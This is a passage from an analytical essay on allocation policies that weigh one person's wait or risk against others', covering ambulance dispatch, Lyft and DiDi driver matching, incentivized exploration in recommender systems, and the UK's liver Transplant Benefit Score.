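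Jagtenberg expects managers to prefer the closest-idle rule because of these long waits, and does not claim that services should adopt the shortcut. When the Markov model minimised the average response time instead of late arrivals, its response times were very close to those of the closest-idle rule. In Utrecht, then, the closest-idle rule works well for keeping the average wait short but poorly for meeting a time limit, at least if dispatchers can change only which ambulance they send.

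How much dispatching can still improve depends on how well anyone can predict emergencies. In *Benchmarking online dispatch algorithms for Emergency Medical Services*, Jagtenberg, van den Berg and van der Mei (2017) calculated the best dispatch decisions for a large Dutch provider if every call were known in advance. Always sending the closest idle ambulance produced 2.7 times as many late arrivals as this ideal, and an alternative heuristic produced 1.9 times as many. No dispatcher could close the whole gap without knowing in advance who will fall ill and where.

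Dispatchers also misjudge the calls they already have. McLay and Mayorga (2013), in *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors*, built a Markov model that maximises cover for patients who are truly at high risk when the dispatcher sees only an estimated priority. They compared its policies with a short-sighted rule and examined the effects of assuming too much or too little risk. In the example with X and Y, suppose one in ten callers labelled low priority is really high priority. The average weight of their minutes rises from 1 to 1.3, and the threshold for protecting an urgent next caller rises from 9.4% to 12.2%. The policy changes little, but the mislabelled caller may be in serious danger and still gets the slower ambulance.

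### Newer methods and the rules that services use

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer tried to shorten the average wait by choosing both which ambulance to send and where it should go after finishing a job. They computed the best decisions for past calls with hindsight, then trained a model to imitate those decisions without knowing which calls would come next. In simulations using emergency call data from San Francisco, the mean response time fell by up to 30% compared with current industry practice. They estimated that earlier methods had achieved gains of 7% to 10% in similar settings. Anticipating later calls therefore does not have to make the average patient wait longer, although it did in Utrecht.

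Guigues and colleagues compared their own method with nine others, including the closest-idle rule, using records from Rio de Janeiro's ambulance service for 2016 to early 2018. For every decision, a computer adds up three quantities and picks the option with the smallest total:

1. the cost of the ambulances it sends now, which depends on response time, priority and whether the crew has suitable training;
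2. a penalty for each patient left waiting in the queue;
3. the expected future cost of leaving each station with fewer ambulances.

The third quantity comes from a model of each station that the computer solves beforehand. In that model, an extra ambulance is worth very little at a station that already has eight. The second quantity lets the dispatcher leave a minor call waiting even when an ambulance is idle.

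The method had the lowest average cost in most of the simulations and was among the best on average response time. It did worse when ambulances were very scarce, because the model treats stations as independent while real crews must often cover for one another. No method did consistently well under those conditions. This limitation matters because present and future callers compete most when ambulances are scarce. Guigues and colleagues regard such a shortage as mainly a resource problem. They also cite a study showing that an earlier rule designed to preserve cover could perform worse than sending the closest ambulance.

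Ambulance services that hold back capacity seem to rely on simpler written rules. San Mateo County Health's *Holding Priority 3 Ambulance Calls* (2004) required the Californian county's dispatch centre to hold Priority 3 requests whenever the "system level" was 2 or below. If a crew on its way to such a patient was diverted to a Priority 1 call at that level, the first patient went back on hold until the level rose to 3. More recently, Global News reported that British Columbia's ambulance service had adopted a policy that lets dispatchers postpone calls that are not life-threatening until more ambulances are free nearby.

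These rules are easy to explain and check but crude, because a count of free ambulances does not reflect where the ambulances are or how likely the next urgent call is. Both determine *p* in the example.

### Matching riders with drivers

Ride-hailing companies face a similar problem thousands of times a minute, and at least two of them use learned value functions to deal with it. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe the system at Lyft, an American company where most of them worked, in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*.

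Lyft collects requests for a few seconds and then matches the whole batch at once. In Lyft's example, Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1 and ten from Rider 2, while Driver B is two minutes from Rider 1 and five from Rider 2. If Rider 1 gets the closest driver, B, Rider 1 waits two minutes and Rider 2 waits ten. Swapping the drivers makes Rider 1 wait one minute longer and Rider 2 five minutes less.

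Batching also makes Rider 1 wait for Rider 2, who appears a minute later in the example. If Lyft held the first request until then, Rider 1 would wait four minutes in total instead of two. Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that longer batches improve the matches but can make riders anxious or lead them to switch to a competitor.

The batch covers only people who have already asked for a ride. To take account of later requests, Lyft estimates *V*(*s*), the amount that an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for that place and time is $225. Lyft updates these values continuously as riders request trips and drivers complete or wait for them. It scores each possible match by

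*r* + (1 − *p*) × (γ^*d* × *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))

where *r* is the expected fare, *p* is now the probability of a cancellation, *s*′ is the driver's position after the trip, *d* is the trip's duration and γ slightly discounts later earnings. The software then picks the set of matches with the highest total score.

Suppose two people want a ride and the only available driver is in a position worth $225. One person would pay $20 to go to a quiet suburb, where the driver's position would be worth $210. The other would pay $15 to go downtown, where it would be worth $230. If we ignore cancellations and discounting, the suburban trip scores 20 + 210 − 225 = 5 and the downtown trip scores 15 + 230 − 225 = 20. The downtown passenger gets the ride despite paying less, partly because someone downtown will probably want a car later.

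Lyft tested the system in 2021 by switching it on and off for whole regions, for the same reason Google did in its routing experiment. The share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of trips with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the added revenue at over $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere.

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, also learns values from live trips. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes the method, which DiDi adopted in full in a major city outside China. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the method raised driver income by 1.3% on average in a two-week test in five cities, with smaller gains in completed trips and answered requests. Larger cities benefited most, and results in the smallest markets were flat or slightly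 negative. During the test, DiDi switched between the old and new systems every three hours. At Lyft, most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so if DiDi's markets adjust as slowly, its test may have missed part of the effect.

Azagirre and colleagues say that Lyft's system benefited riders, drivers and the company. The results support this for the average rider, since finding no car is arguably the worst outcome. The evidence on drivers is thinner because the published results include no figure for their earnings, although more completed trips should raise total earnings. The software also maximises the total across drivers, so it can give one driver a poor trip to let another take a better one.

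Averages also don't show which riders wait longer. The scoring formula disadvantages people whose trips are cheap or end where drivers earn little, and riders in the same neighbourhoods are likely to face longer waits repeatedly. This matters most when cars are scarce. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) explicitly changes the goal from short pickup distances in quiet periods to total driver income at peak times.

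Valuing trips in dollars also makes it hard to separate other users' interests from the company's. A car sent downtown may spare a later passenger a long wait, but the formula counts that benefit as a fare.

### The patient already on the line

Ambulance dispatchers cannot measure priority in fares, and the person they keep waiting may be frightened and in pain. A representative of the paramedics' union in British Columbia objected to the province's policy because patients wait while an ambulance may be sitting in its station, saved for an urgent call. The representative said "it could be hours or days before that call comes in".

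A sensible rule already takes this into account, which partly answers the objection. If the next urgent call is likely to be days away, *p* is tiny and the dispatcher should send the ambulance. But the objection is strong against holding a call, which can delay the caller by far more than 3 minutes. Suppose X is the only idle ambulance and another crew will be free in half an hour. Holding X makes a low-priority caller wait 30 minutes longer. If an urgent call comes in, holding X saves that caller 8 minutes, which count as 32 under the weights from Rio. Holding X is then worthwhile only if an urgent call during that half hour is at least 94% likely. If an urgent caller's minutes count twenty times as much as a low-priority caller's, the threshold drops to 19%.

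Weights that high may be reasonable for cardiac arrest. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer cite a Canadian study in which each additional minute before defibrillation reduced the chance of survival by 23%. At that rate, a patient who waited eight minutes would have about an eighth of the original chance. Guigues and colleagues report that studies of other emergencies often found no statistically significant link between response time and survival. The case for holding ambulances is therefore weaker for "urgent" calls in general than for cardiac arrests.

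Researchers usually respond by limiting which patients can lose out. Several of the rules that Guigues and colleagues review always send the closest ambulance to high-priority patients, and some also set a maximum response time for everyone else, which works as a loss cap. The policy in *Two-Tiered Ambulance Dispatch and Redeployment considering Patient Severity Classification Errors* maximised performance over time and was not required to send the closest ambulance to high-risk patients, but it still passed over the nearest suitable one for fewer than one in ten patients classified as high-risk. Giving high-risk patients the closest ambulance protects only those whom the dispatcher has classified correctly. In Ontario, the City of Greater Sudbury tells low-priority callers that they may get a call back within 30 or 60 minutes to reassess their condition, which could catch some of the mistakes.

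Dispatchers can also send the ambulance at once and divert it if something worse happens. The Government of Quebec says that paramedics driving to a lower-priority call may have to go to an urgent one if no other ambulance is available. The first patient then waits longer only if someone else has actually called. But crews are rarely diverted once they are treating a patient. X would be driving for 4 of its 38 busy minutes, so this option protects the busy area for only about a tenth of the time X is occupied.

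Moving the idle ambulances may help more. The dispatcher could send X to the caller and order Y to X's station. If Y needs ten minutes to get there, the busy area lacks cover for ten minutes instead of 38. With a call every 81 minutes, the chance of a call in that gap is about 12%, and the expected extra wait is less than a minute. The caller gets the closest ambulance, and the next caller is nearly as well protected as if X had stayed. Sending Y to the caller would be better only if the busy area had a call at least every 21 minutes. Jagtenberg reports that a method for moving idle ambulances in this way has been put into practice.

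When some callers still have to wait longer, a service can argue that anyone might be the later caller who benefits. This argument is strongest if the rule shortens the average wait and the losses fall on different people each time. In Utrecht, however, the average wait rose, and the patients most likely to be sent a distant ambulance lived in postcodes served by only one station. McLay and Mayorga's *A Dispatching Model for Server-to-Customer Systems That Balances Efficiency and Equity* addresses this kind of problem by adding fairness constraints to the Markov model. Two of its four constraints protect patients, and the other two protect ambulance crews, whose workloads may otherwise be very unequal.

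## Recommenders that use one person's choice to learn for others

Recommender systems can risk giving one user a worse result to gain information that helps later users, much as ambulance dispatchers sometimes make one caller wait so that a crew is free for the next. If an app sends a diner to a restaurant that nobody has reviewed, the diner may get a bad meal, but later diners will get better advice. *Exploration* means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is, for the benefit of later users. *Exploitation* means choosing whatever looks best on current evidence.

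In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) cite the president of the navigation app Waze, who admitted that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. They add that Waze must limit how often it "sacrifices" drivers this way, or people will stop using it.

### One trial and a hundred users

Suppose a hundred people ask an app, one after another, to choose between two options. Everyone knows that option A is worth 0.6. Option B is new and equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, and a single trial would show which. On average B is worth 0.5, so it looks worse than A.

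An app that always serves the current user best gives A to the first person. B is still untested when the second person arrives, so the app picks A again, and it does the same for everyone after that. The group's total is 60, and there is an even chance that everyone missed an option worth 0.9.

The first person to try B loses 0.1 in expectation. Each later user gains 0.3 if B turns out to be good, which happens half the time, so the average gain per later user is 0.15. A single later user is enough to make the trial worthwhile. If the first of the hundred users tries B, the expected total is 0.5 + 99 × 0.75 = 74.75.

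Compared with the unilateral baseline, the explorer either gains 0.3 or loses 0.5, for an average loss of 0.1.

Publishing every result and letting people choose for themselves doesn't solve the problem, because selfish users make the same choices as the app that only exploits. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2021) proves that with two options of uncertain value, the chance that nobody ever tries the less promising one is at least the difference between their expected values. In this example, that chance is 100%, because A's value is certain.

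### Why a user would agree to explore

An app can recommend B but can't make anyone take it. The recommendation has to meet the *obedience constraint*, the condition that a person who knows the system's rule still does best by following its recommendation. For someone told to take B, this means that

E[value of B − value of A | the app recommends B] ≥ 0

and the same must hold with A and B swapped. Economists call such a rule "Bayesian incentive-compatible".

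Suppose the app gives B to whoever arrives first and then gives everyone else the better option. Arrival order is random and nobody knows their place in line, so each person has a 1% chance of being the explorer. There are three possibilities:

- The user is first. This has probability 0.01, and B is worth 0.5 on average.
- Somebody has already tried B and found it good. This has probability 0.99 × 1/2 = 0.495, and B is worth 0.9.
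- Somebody has already tried B and found it bad. This also has probability 0.495, but then the app recommends A.

A person told to take B can rule out the last case, and therefore expects

(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.495 × 0.9) / (0.01 + 0.495) ≈ 0.89

This is far better than 0.6, so following the advice is rational despite a 2% chance of being the explorer. If the app runs the trial at a random place in the line instead of the first, the figure is 0.88. But if the app tells the explorer their role, that person expects 0.5 and declines, so nobody learns about B.

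The operator can therefore publish the whole rule, including the fact that it will experiment on one user, as long as it doesn't tell that user they are the one. Kremer and colleagues observe that when people don't know their place in line, their interests match those of a planner who maximises the average payoff. In the example, anyone told to take A gets what they would have had without the app, so following a recommendation of B is worthwhile exactly when the average user gains from the app.

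### When people know their place in line

If the hundred users know their places in line, nobody tries B. The first person told to take B knows that nobody has tried it, and declines. The second person knows this and declines too, and so does everyone after them. Kremer and colleagues show that exploration is possible in this case only if A might turn out worse than B's average.

In the paper's example, A is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, and B anything from −5 to 5, so their averages are 2 and 0. The first user takes A, and the app learns its value. If the app published that value, the second user would try B only if A were negative, a one in six chance. If the app instead keeps the value secret and recommends B whenever A is worth 1 or less, the second user can infer from the recommendation that A is worth 0 on average, the same as B, and has no reason to refuse. This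 doubles the chance that the second user tries B to one in three.

A third user who hears "take B" has two possible explanations. Either the second user tried B and it beat A, or A is worth somewhat more than 1 and the third user is the explorer. The app can recommend exploration up to the point where the expected loss in the second case equals the expected gain in the first. Repeating the calculation for each user gives these limits:

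| User | Explores if A is worth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 or less | 33% |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24% |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% |
| 6 | More than 4.45 | 9% |

(The published example has the third user exploring up to 3.23 and the fourth covering the rest, but its arithmetic leaves out the even chance that B disappointed the second user.)

Kremer and colleagues prove that the best obedient policy always has rising limits of this kind. The number of people who might have to explore stays below a fixed bound however many users there are, so the average loss per person, compared with a planner who could give orders, shrinks towards zero as more users arrive. They also consider drivers who know only whether they are travelling before, during or after rush hour. Only the first driver in each period then explores, and the less precisely drivers know their place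 in the sequence, the closer the result comes to the ideal.

### More options and noisy ratings

A city has more than two restaurants, and one bad meal is weak evidence that a restaurant is bad. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extended the result to any fixed number of options with random outcomes. Its method hides one round of exploration among many rounds of exploitation. A user who gets a surprising recommendation can't tell whether it is exploration or exploitation, but exploitation is much more likely.

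Slivkins gives a simple version for two options. With a small probability ε, the app recommends whatever the operator wants to test, and otherwise it recommends what looks best. Users will follow the recommendations if ε is less than a third of the average advantage that the less favoured option turns out to have, counting cases where it has none as zero. For B that average is 0.15, so once the app has some data on B, it could safely use one recommendation in twenty for further tests.

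Researchers measure the loss from learning as *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. Kremer and colleagues had a method for random outcomes whose regret could grow with the number of users *T* as *T*^(2/3). Mansour and colleagues reduced this to roughly the square root of *T*. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, that lowers regret from 10,000 to 1,000. Even if an algorithm could dictate its users' choices, its regret would grow this fast in the worst case.

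Making only recommendations that users are willing to follow adds a fixed loss, which depends on how hard it is to persuade people to try an unpromising option. In some examples, this loss grows exponentially with the number of options. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) shows that this growth is avoidable when the options form a ball in *d*-dimensional space. In that case, the number of users needed for the initial exploration grows only polynomially with *d*.

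### What the proofs assume

In the basic model, the users and the operator start with the same beliefs about the options, which economists call a common prior. Users update their beliefs correctly and trust the operator to follow its stated rule. Each user comes only once and has no other source of information.

The last assumption may not hold, since a driver can hear a traffic report on the radio. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, give an example in which half the users privately see all earlier results. Option 1 is worth anything from 0 to 1, and option 2 has a 40% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. If option 1 is worth more than 0.4, informed users will refuse to be the first to try option 2. Because the app can't tell which users are informed, it can't make a recommendation that everyone would follow,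 and option 2 stays untested. Chakarov and colleagues show that messages other than plain recommendations can make exploration possible here, but that in some other cases no message can.

The common prior matters less than researchers once thought. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) allows users to hold different beliefs, which the operator needn't know. Users must still think that each option has a reasonable chance of being the best, and they must be somewhat unsure of their place in line. The 113,495th customer, for example, could know their position to within about 500. Following the advice is then approximately the best choice for each user, provided the others do too.

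This uncertainty about one's position seems realistic, but people seem less likely to calculate probabilities before watching a video. The companies that run large recommenders judge exploration by whether users are satisfied and come back.

### Experiments on video platforms

Some exploration benefits the person whose recommendations it changes. Even a system with only one user would sometimes show that person an unfamiliar kind of video to learn their tastes. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from showing people new videos to discover which ones deserve a larger audience. They tested this second kind of exploration on one of the largest short-video platforms, which serves billions of people.

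The researchers split the videos along with the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the videos, and they put all videos by the same creator in the same group. An ordinary experiment, which shows new videos to a random group of users and compares those users with everyone else, would have measured the loss to the explorers but missed most of the benefit, because the system also recommends the good videos they discover to the comparison group. Each group's share of the videos also had to match its share of the users. If 5% of users had explored the entire catalogue, they would have spread their attention too thinly to change it much.

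One group got reserved slots for new and little-watched videos, and the other got only the usual recommendations. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it lost access to the reserved slots and depended on the usual recommendations. In the group with reserved slots, 119% more videos then collected over 100 further positive reactions within a week. The number that passed a million within three months was also 51% higher, so exploration helped find future hits.

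The researchers tested whether users benefit from a larger catalogue by randomly removing part of it for some users over four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. This supports the case for exploration only indirectly, because losing familiar videos may hurt more than gaining new ones helps. A separate test supports it more directly. A model trained on data from exploration satisfied users better than one trained without that data, and its lead grew over three months.

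The loss to users with reserved slots is less clear. Su and colleagues say that recommending uncertain content often reduces engagement in the short term, but they don't publish a figure for these users, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation that is easy for option B. The loss may also be avoidable. In another test, the system added random variation to its scores, with more variation where its predictions were less certain, and the number of satisfied daily users rose over six weeks.

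Later work suggests that part of the loss to users was unnecessary. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to Google's exploration system for short videos. It withholds a new video from a user if the predicted chance that they will like it is more than two standard deviations below the video's average so far. If 40 of a video's first 100 viewers liked it, the cutoff is about 30%. After ten viewers with the same success rate, it is about 14%, so the filter blocks fewer recommendations when there is little evidence about a video. Users saw 20% fewer exploratory videos and liked them more, while the number of videos the system could recommend grew by 10%.

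*NEXT* (2026) tested a model that reasons about video content and suggests less obvious follow-ups, on a platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos people saw rose by 0.51%, with no significant increase in negative feedback. These results give no sign that the suggestions made people worse off, though longer watching doesn't prove that they benefited.

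Experiments that split users and videos may understate how well exploration would work at full scale. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a test in which the algorithm stayed the same but viewers could choose from new posts by fewer creators. They finished 19% fewer of the new posts, presumably because fewer of them were a good match.

### Test subjects who never agreed

A person who gets an exploratory recommendation is taking part in an experiment, usually without knowing it. Mansour and colleagues argue that obedient exploration is fair to that person. Anyone can ignore the advice and take the option that looked best beforehand, so following it doesn't lower anyone's expected outcome.

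Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*, object that explorers could have done better without the system and may feel that it betrayed their trust. In the table, the app makes the sixth user the first to try B only when it has data showing that A is worth more than 4.45, while B averages 0. The user accepts because they don't have that data. Mansour and colleagues calculate the expected outcome from the user's information. Bahar and colleagues use the app's information instead, which seems the better test of whether an adviser has been loyal.

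The stricter rule requires that, given all the system's information, each user can expect at least as much as from the option they would have chosen without it. This rules out testing B in the hundred-user example, since any mixture of A and B averages less than 0.6. But suppose the app has found an option C, worth 0.7, that users wouldn't have found themselves. It could then assign each user B or C with equal probability, which gives them 0.6 on average. The benefit from finding C offsets the expected loss from testing B, although a user assigned B still gets an option worth only 0.5 on average.

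Defenders of exploration can reply that everyone benefits from earlier users' trials. Before learning their place in line, each of the hundred expects about 0.75 with the app and 0.6 without it. The reply is weaker for the explorer in that example, who always comes first and so has no earlier trials to benefit from. It is stronger when people return, because an explorer who loses 0.1 on the first visit can expect to gain 0.15 by coming back just once.

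Even so, a benefit gives users a reason to consent but doesn't mean they have consented. The proofs assume that users know the rule, so an operator that explores secretly can't use them as a defence. Mansour and colleagues compare this with medical trials, where patients must get some information about the trial but don't normally learn the interim results. An app could do the same. Patients can also refuse to enrol, and an operator would have to offer users that choice separately.

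Obedience is also a weak requirement. Suppose B turns out to be bad and its owner pays the app for customers. The app could send 58 of the remaining 99 users to B anyway, and a person who knew this rule and was told to take B would still expect slightly more than 0.6 from it. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge that their method also works for an operator with its own goals, such as a shop that prefers to sell expensive products.

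### Who gets explored on

An operator that wants to minimise the total loss from exploration has a reason to test new items on the people its app already serves worst, because they give up less by trying them. Suppose a regular user has a known favourite worth 0.8, while the app's best guess for a newcomer is worth 0.6. If they try a new item worth 0.5 on average, the regular user can expect to lose 0.3 and the newcomer only 0.1. Minimising the total loss therefore means testing on newcomers every time. The same applies to any minority whose tastes the system understands poorly.

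The recommender that Su and colleagues studied was more uncertain about new and unpopular videos, but this uncertainty had almost no correlation (0.02) with how active a user was. That suggests uncertainty didn't lead it to explore much more on newcomers, though it may have done so for other reasons. The figure doesn't cover minorities or measure how much each group lost from a failed recommendation.

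*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) compares a minority's regret when a standard algorithm serves them alone with their regret when it also serves, and learns from, the majority. The majority's data can help the minority a great deal in some settings and seriously harm them in others, and no algorithm can come close to the better of the two results in every setting. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) gives a more optimistic result for a model with known, fixed groups. One group's presence can hurt another over a limited period, but the harm disappears in the long run, though that may not help people who use the system early on.

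Exempting minorities from exploration could also hurt them. Wang and colleagues point out that a niche video may never find the audience it suits, and testing it only on the majority would make it look like a failure. A fairer policy would test such items on the people most likely to enjoy them and spread the remaining trials more widely, perhaps by having users take turns.

Giving everyone the same number of trials may still burden some people more than others. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) compares film ratings from MovieLens with listening histories from Last.fm to study how users fare as a recommender shows them more novel items. Film users often know much of the catalogue, which makes exploration fairly safe. The music catalogue is larger and changes faster, so novelty may be more tiring there. An operator that wants to share the burden fairly would have to estimate how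 much each trial burdens each person, which is hardest for newcomers because it knows least about them.

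## Organ allocation by predicted benefit

A navigation app could avoid overrides by giving every driver the fastest route, though traffic would be worse. An organ service cannot avoid them, because most donated livers go to one adult, and everyone else on the waiting list who could have used that liver goes without it. Receiving it would have been the best option for each of them. The operator can only decide whom to pass over, and some of those people will die before another suitable liver arrives.

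Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, has used a formula to allocate many donated livers. It predicts how long each patient would live with the liver on offer and how long without a transplant, then offers the liver to the patient with the largest difference, known as the Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues believe this was the first scheme anywhere to offer organs by predicted benefit (*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024).

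### The old system and three alternatives

Before 2018, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver, and doctors there chose the recipient. Most centres picked the sickest suitable patient, usually using UKELD, a score based on a few blood tests. A very ill patient in one region could therefore miss a liver that went to a healthier patient in another.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy, traces the scheme to a working group set up in 2013. The group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient registers. It compared the existing arrangements with three rules:

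- *Need*: offer the liver to the patient who would die soonest without a transplant.
- *Utility*: offer it to the patient who would live longest after the transplant.
- *Benefit*: offer it to the patient with the largest difference between the two predictions.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for hospital staff, reports simulations of each rule using 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013. Patient-years are the total years patients are expected to survive, on the list and after a transplant.

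| Rule | Died or left the list because their condition worsened | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing arrangements | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking patients by predicted benefit gave the best results, by a small margin. Ranking by need alone prevented as many deaths and added 606 patient-years, compared with 681 for benefit. The working group recommended ranking by benefit, which required a second prediction for every patient and was harder to explain.

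### Two predictions and their difference

The version of the score launched in 2018 used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The current policy lists 16 and 6. The facts about the patient include age, type of liver disease, several blood tests, kidney support and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. Those about the donor include age, cause of death and diabetes. The British Liver Trust tells patients that their score changes from one liver to the next because it also depends on the donor. Centres must keep sending in new test results, and a patient who has become sicker since the last update will have a score that is too low.

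Two statistical models turn these facts into survival curves, which show the chance of still being alive at each later date. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, describes how statisticians built them. The original waiting-list model drew on 4,827 registrations from 2006 to 2012, and the post-transplant model on 3,484 transplants from the same years. Both are Cox models, which start from a baseline curve *S*₀(*t*) for a reference patient and adjust it for everyone else:

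*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*)^*h*

Here *h* is the patient's risk of death relative to the reference patient's. If 80% of reference patients survive a year, someone with twice the risk has a 64% chance of doing so, because 0.8² = 0.64.

The score is the area between the patient's two curves over five years. The area under a survival curve up to that point equals the time a patient can expect to be alive during those five years, so

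score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The slides and the methods paper confirm the five-year horizon. NHS Blood and Transplant calculates scores to five decimal places to avoid ties, but a difference of one in the fifth place represents less than a second of predicted life, and the models' margins of error are far larger.

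The waiting-list model is harder to build because doctors used to transplant the sickest patients first. This removed those patients from the data on survival without a transplant, which made waiting look safer than it was. To correct for this, the statisticians gave more weight to untransplanted patients who resembled the ones removed. They could do less about the shortage of long-term data. The score needs a prediction for all five years, but so few people were still waiting after two years that the data gave little information about survival beyond that point.

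The score also measures how much a patient loses by being passed over for this liver, assuming they never get a transplant. That assumption overstates the loss for most patients, since around 60% of adults who join the list now get a transplant within a year.

People with sudden liver failure have first claim, followed by smaller groups such as those with a rare cancer called hepatoblastoma. The scheme then ranks the remaining adults by score, provided their blood group is compatible and their weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. It covers only livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. If the donor died because their heart stopped, the liver still goes to a transplant centre, which picks the recipient.

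### How the horizon affects younger patients

Suppose one patient is 30 and another is 60, and a liver would suit either. Without a transplant, the 30-year-old can expect to live four years and the 60-year-old one year. With it, they can expect 35 and 15. If each person's yearly risk of death stays constant, the gain from a transplant depends on how many years the score counts:

| Years counted | Gain at age 30 | Gain at age 60 |
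|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 5.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 20 | 11.3 years | 10.0 years |
| Whole life | 31 years | 14 years |

With a five-year horizon, the 60-year-old scores much higher and gets the liver, and the score does not include the 30 years that the younger patient might live after year five. Doubling the horizon would not change the order. In this example, the younger patient ranks first only if the horizon is about 16 years or longer.

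The short horizon also makes the post-transplant prediction nearly irrelevant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Because that figure is nearly the same for everyone, subtracting expected survival without a transplant from it in effect ranks patients by need. This fits the simulation, in which ranking by need and ranking by benefit performed almost equally well.

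Data from real patients show the same pattern. Researchers calculated scores using the records of people whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023, combined with representative synthetic data. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The table gives medians:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
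|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD, but the older patients scored almost twice as high, and nearly all of the gap came from predicted survival without a transplant. The study modelled scores at one unit, so it does not show how many offers each group missed. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes the study's conclusion that the score can give older patients who are too well to qualify for the list a higher rank than many younger patients with highly urgent disease.

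As one would expect, the gap in waiting times between younger and older patients grew under the scheme. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites BBC figures showing that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than the over-60s. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham whom Narayanan and colleagues quote, said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh figures suggest only that many younger patients had to be much sicker to get an offer.

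The scheme's developers set the cap at five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up data were not. In effect, the lack of longer-term data determined how much weight the scheme gave to a young adult's later years. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group objected through official channels that the cap undercounted what younger people stood to gain.

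There is still a serious argument for treating the older patient first, even when every remaining year of both lives counts. Suppose a second suitable liver arrives a year from now. The 30-year-old has a 78% chance of living long enough to receive it, and the 60-year-old has a 37% chance. Giving the first liver to the 60-year-old then produces about two more years of life in total than giving it to the 30-year-old. Treating the 60-year-old first continues to produce more total years as long as the second liver arrives within about two years.

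The weak point is the assumption that the next liver will go to the 30-year-old. New patients keep joining the list, and if many of them are older and have higher scores, the younger patient can be passed over each time. That may be safe once but not repeatedly, and the score gives no credit for time already spent waiting. Ambulance dispatchers face the same problem with a low-priority caller when urgent calls keep coming in.

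### Why patients with cancer got few offers

People with liver cancer can join the list while their tumours are small and their livers still work fairly well. In the data behind the scheme, 96% were living at home when they registered, compared with 83% of other patients. Their main danger is that the cancer will grow until a transplant can no longer help, and the waiting-list model counts leaving the list for that reason as a death.

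Because so few cancer patients were still waiting after two years, the shape of the survival curve without a transplant depended heavily on modelling choices beyond that point. Suppose that 70% of a group survive two years without a transplant, with deaths spread evenly over that time. If the curve then stays flat, a patient can expect to be alive for 3.8 of the five years the score covers. If it instead falls steadily to 10%, a patient can expect 2.9. With a transplant, the patient can expect 4.3, so the score is 183 days under the first assumption and 511 under the second, even though the recorded deaths are the same in both cases. If the steeper curve is right, few of these patients would be alive much beyond year five without a transplant, but the score leaves out everything they would gain from one after that.

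A separate model for cancer patients caused further problems. Narayanan and colleagues explain that changing only a patient's diagnosis to cancer in the scheme's formula raised their predicted survival without a transplant. They suspect that the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) described the problem in *The Lancet* and argued for more transparency.

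NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring committee had already noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers. A working group formed after a meeting in November 2019, and new estimates came into use in October 2022. The revision used registrations up to 2016 and kept only the factors that predicted survival in the newer data. It also replaced the baseline curves for waiting patients with simulated ones based on other registries and clinical judgement.

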